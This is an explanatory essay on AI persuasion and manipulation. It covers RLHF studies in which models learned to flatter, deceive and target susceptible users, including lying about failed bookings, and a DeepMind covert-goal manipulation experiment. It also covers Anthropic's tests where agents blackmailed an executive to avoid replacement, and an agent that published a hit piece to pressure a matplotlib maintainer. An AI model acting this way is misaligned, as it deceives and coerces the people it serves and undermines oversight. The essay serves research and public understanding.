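The attention argument is weaker when voters go to a chatbot on their own. If nobody has to pay to recruit them, the same calculation gives $1 per persuaded voter (5 cents divided by 5 percentage points). A campaign cannot simply buy that result, because it does not control ChatGPT or Claude. But the company that runs a chatbot could influence its users at almost no extra cost, and outsiders can try to influence the material the chatbot uses.

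NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they use AI chatbots. About 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, said they use them to search for information. These figures cover information of every kind, so they do not show how many people ask about candidates.

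Some people consult chatbots at length about how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's Make America Great Again movement. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, warned that a chatbot may select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings. Such a voter could become more confident without switching, so the effect would not show up in a count of changed votes.

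NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. When the liberal and conservative voters pressed for a quick list, for instance by claiming to be in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI named candidates who matched the voters' politics, but Gemini did not. A list of liberal candidates for governor probably doesn't change a liberal voter's mind. It may matter more for an office such as state comptroller, where she may not know any of the candidates, or in a primary, where they all belong to her party.

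Campaigns also have more opportunity to shape chatbots' answers about less prominent races. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race chatbots seemed to struggle with. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that it would list the race. This helped everyone, but the same approach could favour the candidate who publishes the most material. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to appear in it.

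A chatbot can also keep someone from voting by giving them wrong information, without persuading them of anything. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. It judged that errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, and ChatGPT did so in one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the research used a programming interface where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said a comparison with the ordinary website had produced similar results. The study did not follow actual voters, who might check a deadline elsewhere.

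### Close elections and small effects

A small effect can decide a close election. A margin of 500 votes disappears if 250 people switch from the winner to the runner-up. At the rates in the West Virginia example, switching that many people would take about 1.1 million texts, more than one for each of the roughly 760,000 residents of an average House district. If all the conversations took place just before the vote and none of the effect faded, about 360,000 texts would be enough. If voters started the conversations themselves, 6,250 conversations with a chatbot that favoured one candidate would be enough.

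These figures assume that the other side does nothing and that every conversation is as persuasive as those in the American experiment. The eight-week study gives a reason to doubt that a chatbot could be that persuasive while hiding its aim. But that study tested views on an economic policy, and voters may be easier to influence when they ask about candidates they have never heard of.

Election results would be unlikely to reveal such an effect. Five lasting switches among 23,000 recipients is a change of about 0.02 percentage points. An experiment that randomly chose who received a text and then compared everyone's votes would need about 73 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. The absence of a visible effect is therefore good evidence against large shifts, but very weak evidence against a shift of a few hundred votes in one race.

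A campaign knows whom it texted, so to measure the effect of its texts it could randomly leave some people out and survey both groups. Outside researchers do not know which voters asked ChatGPT or Claude about a race or what answers they received. If those answers moved a few thousand votes across a state, the shift would probably be within the polls' normal error.

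## How models come to manipulate without being told to

In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the chatbot followed instructions to argue covertly. Models also write manipulative replies without being asked to, and researchers have studied two ways this happens. A developer may reward a model for winning people's approval, which it can sometimes get through manipulation. Or someone may give a model a goal that depends on what a person believes, without saying how to reach it.

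### What a reward for approval pays for

The usual name for training a model on people's ratings, as described in the first section, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rating records what someone thinks of a reply at the moment of judging it. If q is the share of people who come away believing that the reply is good, then:

average rating = q × (rating from people who believe it is good) + (1 − q) × (rating from people who don't)

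The quality of the reply affects this sum mainly through q. A better reply usually raises q, but so does wording that makes a poor reply look better than it is.

Suppose a woman has written to her council about the bus to the clinic and asks a chatbot whether the letter is ready to send. The letter names the wrong bus route. An honest reply points out the mistake, while a flattering one calls the letter clear and moving and tells her to post it. In this invented case, people who think they got good help give an average rating of 0.9 and the others give 0.2. The correction satisfies 60% of users and the praise satisfies 80%:

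honest reply = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

flattering reply = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

Training on these ratings makes flattery more likely, although nobody at the company wanted it. If people rated the replies after the council had answered, perhaps only 20% would still think the praise had helped them. The flattering reply's score would then fall to 0.34, well below the honest reply's. But people usually rate a reply within seconds, before they learn what came of it.

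### Training on simulated users

Developers have mostly paid people to rate replies, but ratings from ordinary users are free and reflect what keeps customers satisfied. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and supply the ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then used the updated model in the next round.

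The simulated users talked about personal problems such as drug use, asked whether to try something harmful, discussed politics or tried to book a trip. In the booking task, the tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned it.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted support for them, and it agreed with political views, however extreme. When users were unsure about a harmful choice, it left out the drawbacks. In the booking task, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to discourage them from taking the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

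At first every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction, so the researchers made only some of these users susceptible. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Background information about each user allowed it to tell the two groups apart. That information described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left the description out.

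This kind of behaviour is hard to see in an average, because a sample of 1,000 typical conversations would include only about 20 susceptible users. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after the training, even when the researchers had made every user susceptible.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful replies in conversations about personal problems, but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it talked more users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

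No real users took part, so the experiment shows what training does with ratings of this kind but not how many people give them. The targeting result makes this limitation less serious, because a small minority of users giving such ratings is enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users. It examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude and found that users rated conversations favourably when the model's replies risked undermining their judgement. Those ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

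### When the model cannot tell users apart

Williams and colleagues' model could single out susceptible users because it had clues about who they were. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model learns without such clues. The researchers used an existing system for training empathetic chatbots, which rewards the model based on a simulated user's emotional reaction. About a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from zero to a half and trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on each mixture.

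The researchers then showed the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found half of the posters at fault. Before the training, the model told 34% of the posters at fault that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure unchanged. When the training users included validation-seekers, the figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in their share.

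The training made the model more likely to endorse posters, whether or not they were at fault, without making it worse at recognising who was at fault. It still endorsed posters who were not at fault more often than those who were. Asking for honesty barely helped. When posters at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, the training raised its endorsements by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they made no request.

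When the model had access to the simulated users' wishes during training, it again targeted particular users. It endorsed at least 96% of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others. The two studies suggest that the information a model has about its users affects which ones it flatters. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more of this information than one that starts afresh each time.

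Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment used simulated users and mostly one small model. They also checked models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six they could assess endorsed posters who were at fault more often than the models they were built from did, even when the posters asked for honesty. Those models differed from their originals in several ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that the mix of users matters.

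### Wrong answers that look right

Paid evaluators are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about them, but it can still learn what persuades evaluators in general. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and another to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

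Training raised the share of output that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that was correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted incorrect output. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
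|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few simple tests that evaluators had time to write. The reward had encouraged this, because it gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

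Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of the effect may come from errors in the set-up. They found that the code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model had no access to the stories. Training could therefore only reward convincing arguments, because the model being trained usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it.

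Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, and this time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the old faults, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll co-led the study with simulated users.

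Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about training on questions whose answers can be checked. It is more informative about training on questions that raters cannot check, where a good answer and a convincing one earn the same rating. People ask chatbots many such questions, including what a partner meant by a message and whether a business idea is sound.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its replies earned the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace scenario, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements).

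### Flattery in products

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, to which it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Someone in that state may need the model to question the belief, but may well give a higher rating to a reply that affirms it.

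An update can change many things at once, so a withdrawn product doesn't isolate a cause the way a controlled experiment would. There is separate evidence that human ratings favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data collected by Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

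Flattery did not end with that update. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models took the user's side in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side that was. If both people in a quarrel consult such a model, it may tell each of them that they are right. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model generally gave more positive feedback on a piece of work when the user said they liked it. This happened much less when the model had instructions to be objective, so a company can reduce flattery without retraining.

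Researchers know more about how often models flatter than about what months of flattery do to a person's judgement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models flatter more when a message has emotional content. Citing earlier work, it warns that people who feel validated are more likely to keep talking, disclose more and gradually defer to the model. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a way this could lead to manipulation, in which agreeable replies bring the user back, the user reveals private worries, and the system later exploits them for a hidden purpose. It presents this as a mechanism to test because the studies it cites do not establish the whole sequence.

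### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers have a commercial reason to keep people talking. A developer who rewards a model for longer conversations creates the same problem as one who rewards it for approval. The model can then get as much reward for making it unpleasant to leave as for a worthwhile conversation.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, chatted until the app had replied four times and then sent an ordinary farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user to answer a question or ignored the goodbye.

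The user in this test was a machine, so the replies show what the apps do but not whether a lonely person would stay longer. An outsider also can't tell from the replies alone why the apps respond this way. A company may have rewarded long conversations or written a system prompt that discourages goodbyes, or a model playing a devoted partner might be imitating the clinging lovers in its training text.

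### A goal with the means left open

In the second route, someone gives the model an aim and lets it choose the method. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published the most detailed test of this in March 2026. They tested their own company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. For one group, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. For another, it had only the covert goal and was told not to deceive, which is the condition mentioned in the first section. Both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The control group read one-sided cards instead.

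In the policy studies, the model argued for or against proposals such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks or side effects. Everyone then faced choices that seemed real, such as signing a petition, consulting an adviser or giving up part of a bonus. At the end, the researchers explained that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

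A language model measured propensity by checking every reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and attacks on another group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. If cues occurred independently across replies, a rate of 8.8% would put at least one in about 37% of five-reply conversations. The true share is probably lower, since cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

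The covert goal itself seems to produce many of these cues. In additional conversations with simulated participants, the researchers tested a version of the model whose only task was to help the person decide. The cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate.

These rates depend on a judge that agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, though the judge's errors would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain gaps this large.

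### More manipulation, similar results

The table gives the share of people, calculated from the study's counts, who moved in the direction the model or the cards argued for. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the other side, and "grew firmer" covers those who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
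|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: grew firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: grew firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
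| Health: grew firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where talking to it nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds. Overall, it changed behaviour less than belief. In policy, both versions of the model led more people to sign a petition than the cards did, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In health, neither version reliably changed what people did, and the version with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference.

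The weak results in health may be due more to the comparison than to people's resistance to manipulation. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of its safeguards.

The team counted manipulative cues in real conversations only for policy. There, the model told to manipulate used them in more than three times as many replies as the other version, but it did not reliably beat that version on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the model told to manipulate did reliably better on three of the 12 outcomes, and the two versions did not reliably differ on the other nine. How often a model used manipulative cues was therefore a poor guide to how well it manipulated people.

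One possible reason is that some cues put people off. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the participant's sources of information. But these associations were weak, and the model might have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

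The participants did not seem especially suspicious. In the policy studies, people rated the model with only a covert goal 3.7 out of 5 for giving a balanced and objective view, and the model told to manipulate 3.5. Developers therefore cannot rely on users to report manipulation. Counting cues in transcripts only roughly predicts how many minds a model will change, but the count still matters as a measure of process harm.

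Results in one country also poorly predicted results in another. Indian participants differed reliably from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, the conversations and cards were less likely to strengthen Indian participants' views, but these participants were more likely to act on their final view, which a test of beliefs alone would not have shown.

### Whether the aim is the model's own

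Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by letting a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to a susceptible user. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive for that purpose. This resembles planning, which Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent requires. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the reply. Williams and colleagues think training may have taught the model to justify whatever earned a reward, and they draw no firm conclusion.

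Even if a model really did plan to manipulate one user, that would not show that it had a lasting aim of persuading people. The behaviour that Williams and colleagues trained spread to related tasks and sometimes to quite different ones, but a habit can spread in the same way without any aim behind it. In the Google DeepMind study, the aim came from the prompt, and manipulative cues became rare when researchers prompted the model only to help someone decide. Neither team set out to look for better evidence, such as a model that kept steering people towards the same end after its instructions had changed, or when doing so lowered its reward.

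## Agents that persuade people in pursuit of a goal

In the Google DeepMind study, the prompt specified the belief or choice the model should lead a person to, but an agent's task usually doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. Suppose a city council asks an agent to get a bus service to the clinic running by September. The agent can compare routes, draft a timetable and ask companies for prices without changing anyone's mind. But the service cannot start until a transport officer approves the route, and she thinks too few people would use it. The agent could look for a better route, warn the council that the deadline is at risk, or try to change her mind.

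### The argument in steps

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the argument that machines with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. He also listed social manipulation among six abilities that could make a superintelligent machine powerful, because it could recruit human helpers or talk its keepers into releasing it.

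Applied to ordinary agents, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent has a goal, meaning that it plans towards a result and tries another way when the first one fails.
2. Some steps towards that result need a person's consent or help.
3. Persuading the person is one way to get it.
4. A more capable agent notices such opportunities more often and persuades better.

If all four hold and nothing restrains the agents, more capable agents will persuade people more. That may be harmless. If the transport officer approves the route because the agent showed her passenger figures from a similar town, the agent has persuaded her rationally. The argument implies manipulation only if the agent is also willing to mislead or pressure people when that works better than honesty. Training can affect this willingness separately from capability.

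To have a goal in this sense, the agent only has to keep working towards the bus service until September. It needs no wishes of its own or aims that outlast the task, so people who doubt that language models want anything can still accept that it has a goal.

AI could also change people's beliefs on a large scale without any such goal. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes ideological groups that use AI to win converts and strengthen their members' faith. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), the head of OpenAI worries about a single model that talks to the whole world, learns from it and subtly convinces people of something without intending to. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the small but real example of Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model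 LaMDA was sentient, although Google had never meant it to persuade him of that.

Another objection, this one to the second premise, is that capable agents may not need people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that a superintelligent machine could gain power through human followers, but says it would probably have much quicker routes. Agents might therefore need persuasion less as they learn to do more themselves. But laws and company rules require a person's approval for many decisions, however capable the agent is, and this gives the agent a reason to influence that person.

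The third premise is only that persuasion is one way to get someone's help, which is hard to deny. The argument's weak point is that an agent might not choose persuasion. It could instead offer something in return, ask the council to overrule the officer, or report that it cannot finish the job. An agent that treats a refusal as final would satisfy all four premises without ever pressing anyone.

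Games provide some support for the claim that more capable agents persuade better. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate in private. It predicted what other players intended and adapted its messages accordingly. Burtell and Woodside report that it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Its designers had set its goal and built it to negotiate, so it did not start persuading people on its own. The players had also come to make deals, unlike an official who is content to leave things as they are.

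However, a program that is good at planning is not automatically good at dealing with people. An earlier program learned a message-free version of Diplomacy by playing against itself. It outplayed humans in a two-player version but did very badly alongside programs that had learned from human games. This is less of a problem for language models, which learn from human writing, but it shows that "more capable" can mean different things.

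### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models in which an agent could protect itself by threatening someone. In the best-known version, the agent handled email for a fictional company and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the agent to threaten him, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

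This is coercion more than persuasion, because the threat makes replacing the agent harmful to the executive without giving him any reason to think the agent is worth keeping. The researchers set the goal and the agent chose the blackmail, although the scenario left it few alternatives. The executive was fictional, so the test could not show whether the threat would have worked on a real person.

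The researchers acknowledged that they deliberately restricted the agent's options and placed the important facts close together. A model that has learned from thousands of thrillers may treat an affair mentioned beside a threat of replacement as a cue for blackmail. But when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If it had only been playing along with an obvious story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it thought were tests.

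Anthropic has since reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and the company's later models do not blackmail anyone in this test. That is an improvement, but developers now know the scenario, and newer models are better at recognising tests. The result is therefore limited evidence of what a current agent would do to a person who stood in its way in a situation its developers had not foreseen.

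### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free software that programmers use to draw charts. The agent, using an account called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change to make matplotlib run faster. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on the internet with little supervision. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Shambaugh rejected the change and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, accusing him of prejudice.

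In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had reserved this task for beginners. He describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Shaming someone into agreeing is manipulation, and damaging their reputation until they give in is closer to coercion.

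The agent's post did not persuade Shambaugh, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too unreliable to be worth including anyway. The agent had more success with bystanders. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took its side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post instead of to his account or the full discussion.

His count was informal, and people who comment may differ from those who only read. Some commenters may also have sided with the agent for their own reasons, without having been misled. For example, one reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for its technical weaknesses rather than because of who had submitted it.

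It is less clear whether the agent chose the attack itself. Its operator later came forward anonymously and, Shambaugh reports, called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, he said he had neither asked for the post nor read it before the agent published it. He said he mostly sent short messages, such as "Respond how you want", and that when the agent reported the criticism to him, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for another six days.

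The operator has an obvious reason to minimise his part. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had looked for independent evidence in the account's public activity. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours in. A person could not have typed everything, but could have sent a single instruction to retaliate.

OpenClaw agents also have a personality file that both the operator and the agent can edit. The default version encourages an agent to have opinions and be resourceful before asking for help. Shambaugh suggested that an agent with such a file might interpret a rejection as an attack on its purpose. The Decoder attributes this agent's aggression to its plain-English file, which the operator published. If that is right, a human set the task and at least part of the agent's personality, and the agent chose the target and the method.

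Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the attack, because such harassment is now possible either way. That is true of the harm to the target, but it makes a large difference to how common such attacks become. Attacks that people order will increase with the number of malicious operators, whereas attacks that arise from ordinary instructions could increase with the number of agents.

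According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent the institute was testing in July 2026 used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused. The testers had given the agent only a technical task and had never told it to deceive anyone.

These cases show that agents sometimes press people without being told to, but not how often. An agent that accepts a refusal and moves on goes unreported, and so does one that succeeds quietly, because a maintainer who has been misled may never find out. Publicly known cases will therefore tend to be failed attempts. Even a very low rate could matter if agents become common. If one refusal in 1,000 led an agent to press someone, a million refusals would produce 1,000 such cases.

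### What superhuman persuasion would mean

Altman predicted in an October 2023 post, reproduced in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to very strange outcomes. He did not give a date or define "superhuman" in the post, so it is hard to say what would count against the prediction.

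Burtell and Woodside set a more definite threshold, warning that the spread of systems more persuasive than 99% of humans could seriously damage public discussion. AI may already have passed that threshold in the British text contests, although coached debaters tied with it at about human speed and length, and most of its effect faded within months. A system can be more persuasive than any human without being irresistible.

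For agents, the more important question is how far any persuader could move someone who firmly disagrees. If that limit is low, improvements in models will soon add little persuasive power. If not, the transport officer's judgement may eventually offer little protection against an agent seeking her approval.

### Reasons to expect much stronger persuasion

AI can already write far more than a person can in the same time. Burtell and Woodside add that it does not tire or lose patience. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see him only every few months, while an AI can contact him as often as works best. An agent could send the transport officer a new argument every morning, though this might well annoy her more than it persuades her.

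Small gains in persuasion could matter at high volume. Kokotajlo considers a message that spreads only 10% better than its rivals a big deal. If a message's audience grows by an extra 10% in each round of sharing, after 20 rounds the audience will be about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as large as it would otherwise have been. The growth slows once most people have seen the message, and people who see it may not believe it. Burtell and Woodside worry that if machines did most of society's persuading, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run those machines or on whatever the machines' training rewards.

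AI can also learn from far more conversations than any person. Kokotajlo argues that some persuasive strategies work only after refinement that no human has the data or time to carry out. A common rule of thumb shows how much data it takes to tell which of two strategies works better:

conversations needed for each strategy = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference in effect)²

If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and one strategy is better by 1 point, the comparison needs about 14,400 conversations per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The professional canvassers in the British contests had typically held fewer than that in their whole careers, but a company whose chatbot has millions of users could collect enough in a day.

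An AI agent learning to persuade people would have to find out whether they keep their new opinions, which takes months. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives this slow feedback as one difficulty in training models to persuade. A system that learned only from people's immediate reactions would get better at changing their minds for a short time.

A model might be more persuasive over a long relationship than in any single conversation. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had reached 660 million users by 2020. According to the company's own study, Xiaoice's conversations averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Users of another companion app, Replika, soon felt comfortable sharing intimate details. These findings show attachment, but nobody seems to have measured whether years of it make people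 more likely to accept a companion's advice on politics or money. The assistant that argued covertly for eight weeks had almost no effect, but its users had not chosen it as a companion.

An assistant can also earn trust by being right. Suppose a woman thinks her assistant is equally likely to be one that is right 95% of the time or one that is right 70% of the time. She checks 20 of its answers, and all of them are correct. The odds that it is the more accurate one rise from even to (0.95 ÷ 0.70)²⁰, or about 450 to 1, so she has good reason to believe its next answer even if she cannot check it.

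But she cannot tell from her checks whether the assistant is honest or is accurate only when people can check, because either kind would have given her 20 correct answers. Bostrom described an extreme version, in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to need anyone's trust. An assistant that builds trust this way does not need to be unusually eloquent to persuade people, and experiments in which it talks to strangers would not detect its advantage.

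### Reasons to expect a ceiling

The economist Tyler Cowen, who interviewed Altman, said that as a professor he found people hard to persuade, and that he worried less about AI persuasion than many of his friends in AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that adults, who already hold competing beliefs, are hard to convert to a religion. It argues that most religious growth has come from high birth rates, conquest or official adoption.

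One reader of the essay argues that humans may already be nearly as persuasive as anything can be, because persuading others has long helped people survive and have children. Mathematics did not matter in the same way, so machines have more room to surpass people there. This would reverse the order in Altman's forecast. The argument is weaker for methods that no human ancestor could have used, such as comparing millions of conversations.

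Bigger models have been only modestly more persuasive. In the 19-model study, ten times the computing power added less than two points. AI also lacks some ordinary sources of credibility. Burtell and Woodside point out that it has no body language or first-hand experience, so it cannot honestly recommend a restaurant because it enjoyed the soup. Generated voices and faces might supply some of the missing signals, but they would not give AI first-hand experience.

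The need to get people's attention limits campaigns more than it limits agents carrying out tasks. A voter can ignore a text message, but the transport officer has to read applications as part of her job, so an agent that needs her approval already has her attention. However, she may also have expertise, written criteria and colleagues to consult, which participants in online experiments usually lack.

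People may also become more suspicious as they meet more persuasive machines. Kokotajlo quotes a suggestion that people without trusted filters might ignore sophisticated arguments and judge only whether the speaker seems to be on their side. That would protect them from some manipulation, but a transport officer who discounted everything agents sent her would also miss accurate figures about the clinic. The suspicion might not last, since Burtell and Woodside note that people sometimes find machines more trustworthy than humans.

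Distrust works best against a persuader with a reputation to lose. When the news site Ars Technica covered the matplotlib case, it attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasts this with an agent that cannot be held responsible and anyone can copy. An AI company whose product misled people would also risk its reputation, but an anonymous operator could start again under another name.

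Finally, people could use their own AI advisers. Burtell and Woodside suggest training models to spot deceptive statements and warn the reader. Using more than one adviser helps only if they make different mistakes. If two advisers each miss one misleading claim in five, and their errors are independent, both miss the same claim only one time in 25. But two advisers running on the same model may miss nearly the same claims, so the second adds little.

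Kokotajlo thinks it is possible but unlikely that the truth would win if every side had powerful tools for making arguments, because two decades of widespread internet use do not seem to have had that effect. He also expects larger ideologies to have more money and data, and therefore better tools. Rival advisers would do little to help someone who consults only the one that shares her views.

### Whether slightly better is enough

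*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a limit on how persuasive AI can become might not protect anyone. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte gained enormous power with human abilities, so a machine might only need to match them and work through human followers. It could also support many candidates and concentrate on those who made progress. A critic quoted in the essay replies that people who want power face competitors, and that societies notice new tactics and resist them.

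Suppose, for illustration, that the machine makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if each attempt also has a 2% chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and a single exposure could put everyone else on guard. Making many attempts therefore depends on society being slow to react. Historical dictators are poor evidence of the odds, because historians write little about the many people who tried and failed.

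The essay also mentions people whom chatbots have drawn into delusions. Altman called this a very tiny problem but not a negligible one, and spoke of a few basis points (hundredths of a percent) of people who are close to losing touch with reality. He said about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, used ChatGPT each week, so each basis point would represent 80,000 people. These figures are rough, but they show why an average effect can be misleading when an agent may need only one person to do what it asks, rather than the many voters a campaign has to sway slightly.

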